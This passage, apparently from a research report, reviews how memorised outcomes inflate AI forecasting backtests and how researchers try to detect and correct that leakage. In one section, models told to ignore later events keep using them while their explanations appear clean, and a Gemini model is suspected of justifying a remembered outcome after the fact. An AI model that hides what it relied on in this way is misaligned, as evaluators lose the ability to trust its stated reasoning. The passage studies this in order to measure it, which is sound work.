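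A model that can recall an outcome doesn't always use it in a forecast. Li, Wan and colleagues (*FinCutBench*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to give companies' quarterly earnings per share from memory. It came close on 87% of results published before its knowledge began to fade and on 31% of those published after it had run out. They then gave it older financial data and asked it to forecast the same results. Its errors were larger for the later results, but the errors of Qwen2.5-72B, a much older model, grew by about as much, so there is no sign that Sol used its memory. However, all four models tested on ranking US shares by their returns over a month did worse relative to Qwen2.5-72B after their knowledge ran out. That suggests memory had helped, although the later period was only three months long for three of the models.

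### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, not to help forecasters separate training data from test data. A cutoff may refer only to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, sometimes with newer material such as users' ratings of its answers. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic lists user data and text generated by other models among the training data. If a newer model wrote some of that text, the text could contain facts from after the cutoff.

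A developer's own pages can give different training cutoffs for a model. Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that date only as the reliable cutoff for what seems to be the same model, and lists training data up to January 2026.

Information from after a model's training cutoff can also reach it through the system prompt, the instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The prompt also reportedly contained the phrase "semiconductor export restrictions 2025", which could help the model answer a question about AI chips. A developer can avoid this by running backtests through an interface that adds no such prompt.

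Paleka and colleagues also tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they changed the system prompt to give a cutoff of November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not announced until 8 November, after the stated cutoff. But they doubt this example, because October news reports had discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the most likely date.

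FutureSearch acknowledges that small fine-tuning updates could teach a model about events after its cutoff, but reports that it has never seen this in its tests. To illustrate a cutoff, it suggests asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, with web access off, who won New York's mayoral election in November 2025. Such a direct question can miss leakage, because many models decline to answer questions about events after their stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped at the end of October 2023, consistent with its stated cutoff. But it declined 99% of the later questions, so the test could not show whether it knew some of the answers.

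*FinCutBench* makes models choose one of four answers, so they cannot decline to answer. It has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all on financial facts that became public in that month. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy and recorded the first month in which the curve reached its later, low level. They repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions to see how much the recorded month varied.

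| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at low accuracy | Middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

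GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was still above its low level on facts from May, the month after its stated cutoff, so it seems to know some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge seems to extend further past its stated cutoff, but only a third of the resamples put the boundary in June, and a boundary in March would fit the stated date. The researchers ran these tests in October and warn that a developer may update a model without changing its name. An updated model could know facts from after its release date, so that date would not be a safe limit on its knowledge either.

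A measured boundary doesn't guarantee that a model can't recall later events either. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy reached the low level five months before its training data ends, so the thinly covered events of those months didn't clearly raise its average accuracy. The model could still remember a famous event from those months well, such as the release of a leading AI model.

### Telling a model to forget

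If a model has seen later events, a developer can instruct it to ignore them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on questions directly about a later change, such as who was president of the United States, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

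Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of them, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking an ordinary model to reason made it do worse. GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", perhaps because the extra steps led it to recall later facts. The rate rose to 66.4% when the model first restated its cutoff and then listed relevant facts with their years.

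Even with the best prompt, each of the three models that Asai and colleagues tested failed on more than a quarter of the indirect questions. The rates depend heavily on which questions are used. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on only 14.4% of indirect questions in the earlier study, which did not limit the set to questions that every model could answer correctly without the instruction.

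These tests check whether a model changes its answer, but memory can improve a forecast even when the forecast states no later fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared forecasting scores in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 201 Metaculus questions that had resolved before all of the models' cutoffs and 276 that had resolved after all of them. Both sets were about equally hard for people, whose early crowd forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models did much better on the older set. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed 48% of this advantage.

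Some of the remaining 52% may not be leakage. The older questions resolved within about 16 months of January 2023 and the newer ones at least two years after it, so a model that followed the instruction would have had to forecast further ahead on the newer set. The human scores don't control for this, because people forecast with the news available at the time.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives more convincing evidence of recall. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204. DeepSeek's stated training cutoff was around the end of that quarter, while GPT-5.1's was in September, before the quarter began. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have read about, DeepSeek did slightly worse, with about 0.23 against 0.21.

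Reasoning models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than other models did (0.086 versus 0.064 in Brier score), even though they had been better at changing their answers in the test by Gao and colleagues. Evidently, a model can give the answer an ignorant person would give and still use its knowledge when it forecasts.

A model's explanation does not reliably show whether it recalled the outcome. When the models had to explain their forecasts, an automated audit found no later information in more than 98% of the explanations, yet the models kept their advantage on older questions. Some leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite the instruction, gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and described the parliamentary votes that had approved it. Other explanations are ambiguous. A Gemini model gave only a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and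 Ukraine by January 2024, explaining that such conflicts rarely end within a year. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model recalled the outcome and produced a justification for it, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same explanation.

### Dating each claim in an explanation

Zhang and colleagues developed a more detailed audit that measures how much each leaked claim affects the forecast. A language model splits the explanation into individual factual claims. Claims that state the outcome or its consequences count as leaked, and timeless facts count as safe. For most of the rest, the audit checks when the information first became public, using a search if the model's date is missing or implausible.

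To weigh the claims, the pipeline repeats the forecast with different subsets of them. Suppose an explanation on Kestrel contains two claims, that two laboratories plan releases in October (safe) and that a harder version came out in December (leaked). The forecast is 50% with neither claim, 60% with only the first, 90% with only the second and 94% with both. The first claim adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 7. The leaked claim adds 40 or 34, for an average of 37. These averages are called Shapley values, and the leaked share of the reasoning is

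Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|,

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim leaked and 0 if not. Here it is 37/44, or 84%. With many claims there are too many subsets to try, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample.

In one real example, the question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5-35B cited his settlement with the US financial regulator and dated it to late August, but the settlement came on 29 September. The leaked share was 46%. An audit that relied on the model's own dates would have missed most of the leakage.

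Zhang and colleagues also built a forecasting method, TimeSPEC, that uses this kind of audit to remove leaks. The model searches with a date filter, then drafts a forecast and an explanation. A supervisor checks each claim, and if any has leaked, the model searches again and writes a new draft. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

TimeSPEC was tested on 1,942 general forecasting questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models. Each cell below gives the leaked share, then the Brier score.

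| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and claim checks | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Compared with date-filtered search alone, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share by 83–89% and worsened the Brier score by 0.003–0.015. Without search, the leaked share was at most 0.6% on 827 questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Memory could not have revealed those outcomes, so the audit raises few false alarms about memory.

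A high leaked share is good evidence of a problem, but the low shares in the first row are weaker evidence that the forecasts were clean, because the audit measures only how far the claims move the forecast from its starting point. If a model remembers that a system passed 80% on Kestrel, it may start at 95% before it reads any claim, and the audit would count none of that confidence as leakage. TimeSPEC has the same weakness, because the model that makes the final forecast still has its memory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked information but does not remove it.

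The effect of the checks also depends on the task. When Qwen3.5-35B ranked stocks during the first months of the pandemic, TimeSPEC lowered its score from 0.704 to 0.613, where random ranking scores 0.5. On US Supreme Court cases, where precedents provide much of the evidence, the score barely changed (0.815 to 0.818). None of these tests covered AI progress. Questions about an unexpected jump in capability may resemble the stock rankings more than the court cases, because little of the evidence exists beforehand.

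### Training only on older text

A model cannot recall outcomes from after the as-of date if all its training text was written before then. In *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They checked the cutoffs by measuring how well the models predicted text from different years. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, text from later years was steadily harder to predict, as expected if the model had not been trained on it.

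For *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a copy at the end of each year's text from 2013 to 2024. On seven tests of common sense and language understanding, the 2024 copy averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size without a date restriction. The gap was about a point on one test of everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%) but 27 points on a set of easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%). These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that avoiding later information reduces ability very little.

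The date restriction may explain little of this gap, because the models also differ in design and training data, and Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. But a larger model would need more text from before the cutoff, and less of it exists for earlier cutoffs. A long backtest would also require their models from earlier years, which were trained on less text than the 2024 model.

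The examples used to fine-tune a model to follow instructions may also mention events after its cutoff. Kelly and colleagues filtered theirs by date, which left 386,584 of the 456,304 examples in the largest set. The resulting model followed 31.3% of instructions on a test of simple requirements such as length limits and keywords, averaged over four scoring methods. ChronoGPT-Instruct, an earlier series with cutoffs going back to 1999, scored 25.0%. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, acknowledges that the date restriction limits performance and offers the models mainly as a cautious baseline for estimating how much leakage raises a score.

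These models are too weak to replace the ones in a current forecasting pipeline. The model from Kelly and colleagues can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly three pages of text, so it could not take in the ten news articles a typical pipeline collects for one question. It would probably also fail to return its forecast in the required format much of the time.

Models trained only on text from before a past date could allow tests of long forecasts of AI progress, which no current model can do. FutureSearch mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model on text up to 2019 and ask it to predict events such as COVID-19. The same model could forecast the AI advances of the early 2020s without having read about them. If it failed to foresee ChatGPT, the reason might be its small size more than the difficulty of the question.

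## Can a backtest score be corrected for leakage?

A model that remembers outcomes scores too well in a backtest. If developers could measure how much of the score comes from memory, they could remove that part and still use the backtest. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, examine when this is possible. They call the improvement due to leakage "inflation" and the score without it the leakage-adjusted score. Their models forecast without search, so the results cover only leakage from memory.

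### Why the usual check misleads

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved afterward. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the developer concludes that it learned the outcomes during training.

Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of comparison on questions whose outcomes the models should not have been able to remember. They collected 1,646 market questions from ForecastBench that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026, each with a crowd forecast made before the outcome. For each of five leading models, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff and split them into an earlier and a later half. They scored each model by how much its Brier score beat the crowd's.

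GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A developer who attributed these gaps to leakage would have been wrong, because the events happened after the four models' training data ended.

Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that a model's legitimate knowledge is also densest near its cutoff. A model with a June 2026 cutoff knows roughly what the best Kestrel score was that month. This helps a lot with a question that resolves in August and much less with one that resolves the following March, even though the model has read about neither outcome. A model benefits from both recent knowledge and remembered outcomes on questions that resolve just before its cutoff, so a gap in scores cannot show how much each contributed.

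The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which was not significant. It had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period, March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, as expected if freshness is the cause. But the upper bounds of the 95% intervals ranged from 0.042 to 0.058, so moderate gaps may remain.

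They also take the shrinking gaps as a sign that the stated cutoffs are accurate, which is less convincing. GPT-5's gap would shrink in the same way if its training data ran a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, because the shared period includes no questions from those months.

Checking for a drop in scores after the cutoff can also miss real leakage. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared fill-in-the-blank questions with questions rewritten by a language model, both based on the same documents, and found very different patterns over time. Rewriting the problems in a coding benchmark also removed its drop in scores after the cutoff. Many forecasting pipelines use a model to write their questions, so a steady score over time is weak evidence that their backtests are free of leakage.

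*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) applies the check to a task close to forecasting AI progress. GPT-4.1's hit rate was 74.4% on periods its training data might cover and 72.8% on later ones, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). The two sets also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of the topics, so the researchers do not treat the result as evidence that their test is free of leakage.

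### What the scores cannot reveal

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of ordinary backtest data can settle the matter. Let g be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, negative if it resolved before the cutoff, and let x be its difficulty, measured for example by the crowd forecast. They write the model's average Brier score as

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g).

Here m₀ is the score the model would get from legitimate knowledge alone, and L is the reduction due to leakage. They assume that L is zero after the cutoff and never negative before it. The inflation B is the average of L over questions from before the cutoff:

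B = E[L | g < 0].

By the theorem, the forecasts, outcomes, difficulties and dates are consistent with every value of B from 0 to E[1 − m | g < 0].

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. It may be an honest forecaster with a score of 0.15, or one with an honest score of 0.25 that gained 0.10 from memory. To prove the general result, choose any number t between 0 and 1 and set, for questions before the cutoff,

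m₀ = m + t(1 − m) and L = t(1 − m).

Whatever t is, the difference is m, the honest score stays between 0 and 1, and the leakage is never negative, so every value of t fits the data perfectly. More questions would give a more precise estimate of the 0.15 but would not narrow the range of t. Scores from after the cutoff don't help either, because the theorem puts no limit on how honest accuracy changes over time.

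The upper end of the range is unrealistic, since only a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong would have an honest score of 1. If the honest score is at least as good as that of a constant forecast of 0.5, the inflation in the example is at most 0.10. This limit is still about ten times the improvement from the best search method in the backtest by Alur and colleagues.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, had already proved a related result, that a model's forecasting skill cannot be inferred from its outputs once it has seen the outcomes. They asked GPT-4o whether economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5% and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it, but only 40% for quarters after its real cutoff. A lower score under the instruction would have been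 no more informative, because the model might have been imitating a worse forecaster. Zhang and Stadie add the role of fresh knowledge and ways to measure score inflation by bringing in outside information.

### How much partial recall is worth

A model may remember only part of what happened. Zhang and Stadie represent this by supposing that memory pulls the honest forecast, h, some fraction w of the way towards the outcome, o:

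p = (1 − w)h + wo.

Subtracting o from both sides gives p − o = (1 − w)(h − o), so leakage shrinks the error by the factor 1 − w. If b₀ = (h − o)² is the honest Brier score, the score with leakage is (1 − w)²b₀, and the saving is

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

Suppose an honest model gives a 40% chance that a system will reach 80% on Kestrel, and one does.

| Share recalled (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
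|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A model that recalls half the signal gets three quarters of the possible gain in Brier score, because the score squares errors and halving an error removes three quarters of its penalty. This disproportionate gain is specific to the Brier score. On a test that counts solved coding problems, a model that reproduces a memorized solution half the time gets half the possible gain.

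The factor b₀ limits how much memory can improve the score. If the honest forecast for an event that happened had been 0.9, its Brier score would have been 0.01, and perfect recall could improve it by at most 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most for outcomes that would have surprised an honest forecaster and that the training data covered well.

The formula alone cannot correct a score, because nobody knows w for a commercial model. If w were the same on every question, a measured score of 0.10 would imply a score without leakage of 0.16 for w = 0.2 and 0.28 for w = 0.4.

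The formula also assumes that a model's memories of outcomes are always correct. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about prediction markets from 2023 and 2024. The models sometimes reported remembering an outcome that had not occurred, and their Brier scores in those cases were poor. Such false memories make a backtest score understate the model's forecasting ability. Zhang and Stadie's two methods for measuring leakage do not use the formula and capture the net effect of true and false memories.

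### Two ways to measure the inflation

The first method looks for a jump in error at a known training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the average Brier score is 0.13 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.18 on those that resolved just after it, the jump of 0.05 measures the leakage at that point. In symbols, the jump is

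J = m(x, 0⁺) − m(x, 0⁻) = L(x, 0⁻),

where 0⁺ and 0⁻ mean just after and just before the cutoff. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity. It depends on the assumption that honest error does not itself jump at the cutoff.

Its main weakness is that it measures leakage only at the cutoff, whereas a backtest score averages over the whole period before it. Leakage may be larger for events a year earlier, because more articles about them had time to enter the training data. To correct the whole score, a developer would have to extend the trend in leakage-free error backwards from the clean period. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used.

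The second method compares the model with another that is known to be clean, usually one with an earlier cutoff. Suppose the tested model's average Brier score rises from 0.14 on questions before its cutoff to 0.20 on those after it, while the clean model's rises from 0.19 to 0.21 on the same questions. The clean model's rise of 0.02 shows how much worse an honest forecaster does on the later questions, so the other 0.04 is inflation. The leakage-adjusted score is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. In general,

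B = Δ(tested model) − Δ(clean model),

where Δ is the rise in the average score from before to after, with the same mix of questions in both periods. This is a difference-in-differences estimate. The models need not be equally accurate, but honest accuracy must change by the same amount in both.

A badly matched clean model breaks that assumption. Zhang and Stadie showed this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data ends in September 2021. It already lacked recent knowledge, so its accuracy could not decline as a newer model's does. Using it instead of GPT-5 as the clean model raised the estimated inflation of Qwen3.5-35B from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither estimate differed significantly from zero. A mismatch in the other direction can hide leakage.

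Suitable clean models are also scarce, since a model must be old enough to be clean and recent enough to be comparable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for clean models to compare with newer ones on standard benchmarks. Among 12 models, none was clean for 9 of the 11 benchmarks. Among 69 models, the few clean ones were so old and weak that weighting the questions differently switched the estimated effect on one benchmark from positive to negative.

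Other methods can detect leakage but cannot provide a corrected score. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimate how likely it is that each prompt appeared in the training data, then test whether the model forecasts better on prompts that are more likely to have appeared. Zhang and Stadie also tried a test based on paraphrased questions. It worked on models with planted leakage, but its result on a commercial-scale model depended on how they corrected for overconfidence.

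### Tests with planted leakage

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on about 95 million tokens of text, mixed with invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One model was trained on articles that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same articles with the outcomes removed, which gave it the same recent knowledge without the answers. Zhang and Stadie also randomly varied the number of copies of an article for each question, from 0 to 64.

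The copy that had seen the outcomes beat the other by about 0.01 in Brier score on questions with one article, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. On questions with no article, the two copies scored about the same (−0.003). Separate experimental models, trained from scratch on text containing benchmark questions, showed the same pattern. Their accuracy rose by 1 percentage point when a question appeared once, 21 points when it appeared 16 times and 40 points when it appeared 256 times.

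The results only partly fit the formula. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five groups by the clean copy's error. With 64 articles, the inflation rose from 0.010 in the group with the smallest errors to 0.128 in the group with the largest. That last value was lower than the formula predicted because the model recalled less on those questions, with a w of about 0.16 compared with roughly 0.5 on the easiest ones.

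This grouping also favours the formula, because the clean copy's error is part of the difference being measured. Questions on which the clean copy had a large error by chance end up in the last group and make the inflation there look larger. Sorting questions instead by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand made the pattern disappear. The inflation was 0.068 in the two more certain thirds and 0.053 in the most uncertain third, where the formula predicted 0.127. The claim that leakage concentrates on hard questions is therefore less well supported than the dose results.

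The jump method detected the leakage at the right date but overestimated its size. It estimated a jump of 0.052 for the copy with the outcomes and 0.012 for the clean copy, and neither copy showed a significant jump at a false cutoff four months earlier. The true average inflation was 0.024, so a developer who added 0.052 to the score would have corrected it by more than twice the right amount.

Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, and the model learned to favour No on every question. This bias did little harm to its forecasts before the cutoff, where few questions resolved Yes, but it made later forecasts worse and so enlarged the jump. Ordinary training data would probably cause a weaker bias, because its articles are more varied. Zhang and Stadie advise reading a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, not as a correction to apply to each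 question.

### Results on leading models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to commercial and open-weight models. The smallest detectable effect in the table is 2.8 times the standard error. True leakage of that size would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time.

| Model | Method | Estimate (95% interval) | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
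| Kimi K2.6 | Jump | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Clean model | 0.020 (−0.063 to 0.074) | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Clean model | −0.016 (−0.058 to 0.010) | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Clean model | −0.034 (−0.088 to −0.000) | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Clean model | −0.031 (−0.076 to −0.002) | 0.052 |
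| MiniMax-M3 | Clean model | −0.000 (−0.039 to 0.026) | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly positive. But the planted leakage had a true average of 0.024, about half the smallest effect any of these tests could reliably detect. Leakage several times as large as the benefit of a better search method could have gone unnoticed.

The comparisons with a clean model can also miss some leakage. They all divide the questions at July 2025, but the training data of Qwen3.5-35B and MiniMax-M3 runs later than that. Leakage that helped these models equally on questions from before and after that date would cancel out.

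Zhang and Stadie used a more sensitive test, comparing GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts from its relatives GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. The archived forecasts come from ForecastBench and cannot contain leakage, because the models submitted them before the outcomes existed. In this test, GPT-5.5's advantage did fall at its December 2025 cutoff, by 0.078 (interval 0.057 to 0.124).

This is fairly good evidence of leakage, although only 60 of the 399 questions came from before the cutoff. Jumps also appeared at dates when no model had a cutoff, but none was larger than 0.048. The lower estimate for GPT-5.5 in the table is based on two comparison models with January 2026 cutoffs. Their training data might include the same outcomes, which would hide some of the leakage.

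The jump method also worked on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with known release dates. It found jumps of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs, and no significant jump at the other dates tested. However, its estimate for GPT-5 was significantly negative, at −11.9 points. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the comparison models, which improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. A positive error of that size would have looked like strong evidence of leakage.

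### Backtests on AI milestones

None of these tests covered questions about AI progress separately. These are a hard case because outcomes often surprise forecasters and there are few questions to test.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecast from its 2025 survey as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth. But there were still large misses, such as a cybersecurity benchmark on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

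Leakage could hide this kind of underestimation. Suppose a model without leakage gives each of 50 milestones a 20% chance, and 30 of them happen. Its average Brier score is 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If leakage moves each forecast halfway to the outcome (w = 0.5), the forecasts become 60% for the milestones that happened and 10% for the others, and the score falls to 0.10. A model that badly underestimates AI progress would then look about as accurate as the best systems on general questions. Even with a w of 0.16, the low value from the planted test, the score would improve to 0.28.

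A small backtest has almost no chance of measuring the effect of leakage. The comparison for MiniMax-M3 could detect an effect as small as 0.046, using 265 questions before the dividing date and 1,207 after it. With 30 AI questions on each side and the same variation between questions, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.18, which is larger than many systems' Brier scores. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would take about 31,000 questions in the original proportions. Both estimates are too low for AI questions, because a single model release can decide many of them at once.

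Such releases can also violate the assumption behind the jump method. If a laboratory releases a model just after the cutoff that breaks ten benchmark records, even forecasts made without leakage will suddenly get worse, and the jump will look like leakage. Testing a clean model on the same questions would help to distinguish the effect of the release from leakage. But a well-matched clean model is especially hard to find for this subject because knowledge of AI systems goes out of date quickly, as the tests by Shan and colleagues showed.

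A developer with a few dozen AI milestones therefore has little basis for publishing a leakage-adjusted score. It is safer to report the score on only the questions that resolved well after the cutoff, with its wide margin of error, or to run a live test. Zhang and Stadie also prefer a live test when time allows.

A contaminated backtest may still be useful for ranking forecasters if leakage helps them all equally. Xiao and Cheng compared the rankings of 47 public models on original benchmark questions and on paraphrased ones, which are harder to answer from memory. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. But in a backtest, models with different training cutoffs have seen different outcomes, so a newer model can rank higher just because it remembers more. Comparing two designs built on the same model avoids that problem, unless one of them prompts the model to recall more, for example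 by asking for more background facts.

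## What goes wrong when a model writes and resolves the questions?

A backtest can mislead even if the forecaster sees nothing from after the as-of date, because whoever chose the questions may have known how they turned out. Live tests avoid that problem, but they still need clear questions and correct outcomes, and in many pipelines a model supplies both.

### Questions that could resolve only one way

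In a 2026 backtest that keeps only resolved questions, logical leakage gives away some answers. If "Will an AI system reach this score by 2030?" has already resolved, the answer must be Yes, because a No could not be confirmed until 2030. A question about whether today's record would stand until 2030 must likewise have resolved No, because it could resolve early only if someone broke the record.

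Paleka and colleagues found such questions in two earlier datasets. Halawi and colleagues (2024) had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by then only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of their questions had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset of questions that resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. A forecaster who averages a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and gets these 10% exactly right would average 0.18 overall. That improvement is about twice what the best search method achieved in the backtest by Alur and colleagues.

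A model can exploit this only if it suspects it is in a backtest. Developers usually tell the model that today is the as-of date, but other software may reveal the real date. In FABench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol ran inside OpenAI's Codex program, which also gives the model the date of the run.

FABench itself seems to contain some of these questions. Wang and colleagues kept only Polymarket questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026, yet one of their examples is whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September, which could not have resolved No by the 16th. Another set, with as-of dates in March 2026, includes at least one question with a deadline around the end of 2027, more than a year after the researchers scored it.

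Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could be verified at the time of the test. In practice, the developer keeps only questions whose deadlines have passed. On 5 December 2026, the developer would keep the question about reaching 80% on Kestrel by 30 November and drop the version with a 2030 deadline, even though a system has already passed 80%. This rule removes the long-range questions that matter most for forecasting AI progress.

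Selecting questions by the date they closed doesn't satisfy the rule. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 230 Polymarket events that opened and closed between March and May 2026. A market that opened in March on whether a laboratory would release a model by December could enter the test only if it closed early, which would normally mean the laboratory had released the model.

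To avoid trivial questions, Ye and colleagues also removed events when the market had been nearly certain of the correct outcome. This filter depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 markets each give an event a 97% chance, and 97 of the events happen. The filter removes those 97 and keeps the three surprises, on which a sensible forecast of 97% gets a Brier score of 0.94. Confident forecasters therefore look worse than they are. The market still beat all 12 models, so its real lead may be larger than reported.

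### Questions written from later news

Some developers have a model read news articles from after the as-of date and write questions that someone could have asked beforehand. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built a large question set this way for *Are LLMs Prescient?*. They prompt the model to find an event that was new on the day of publication, and to report that there is none if the article only discusses an ongoing topic. News articles seldom cover events that failed to happen, so this method seldom produces questions about them.

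Details from the article also end up in the question. One question in the set asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. A reasonable forecaster who hadn't seen the article would put the chance close to zero, but anyone who knew that the questions come from articles would guess Yes, correctly. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgment subjective. An AI equivalent would be "Will a start-up from Lyon score 81% on Kestrel in the first week of November?"

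To measure how much the wording of the questions reveals about their answers, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, which they had balanced so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, it got up to 80%. The same kind of classifier got only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, so ordinary base rates explain little of its success.

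A forecaster who always gave 80% to the classifier's answer, and was right 80% of the time, would have a Brier score of 0.16. That would look like skill, even though the forecaster knew nothing about the events.
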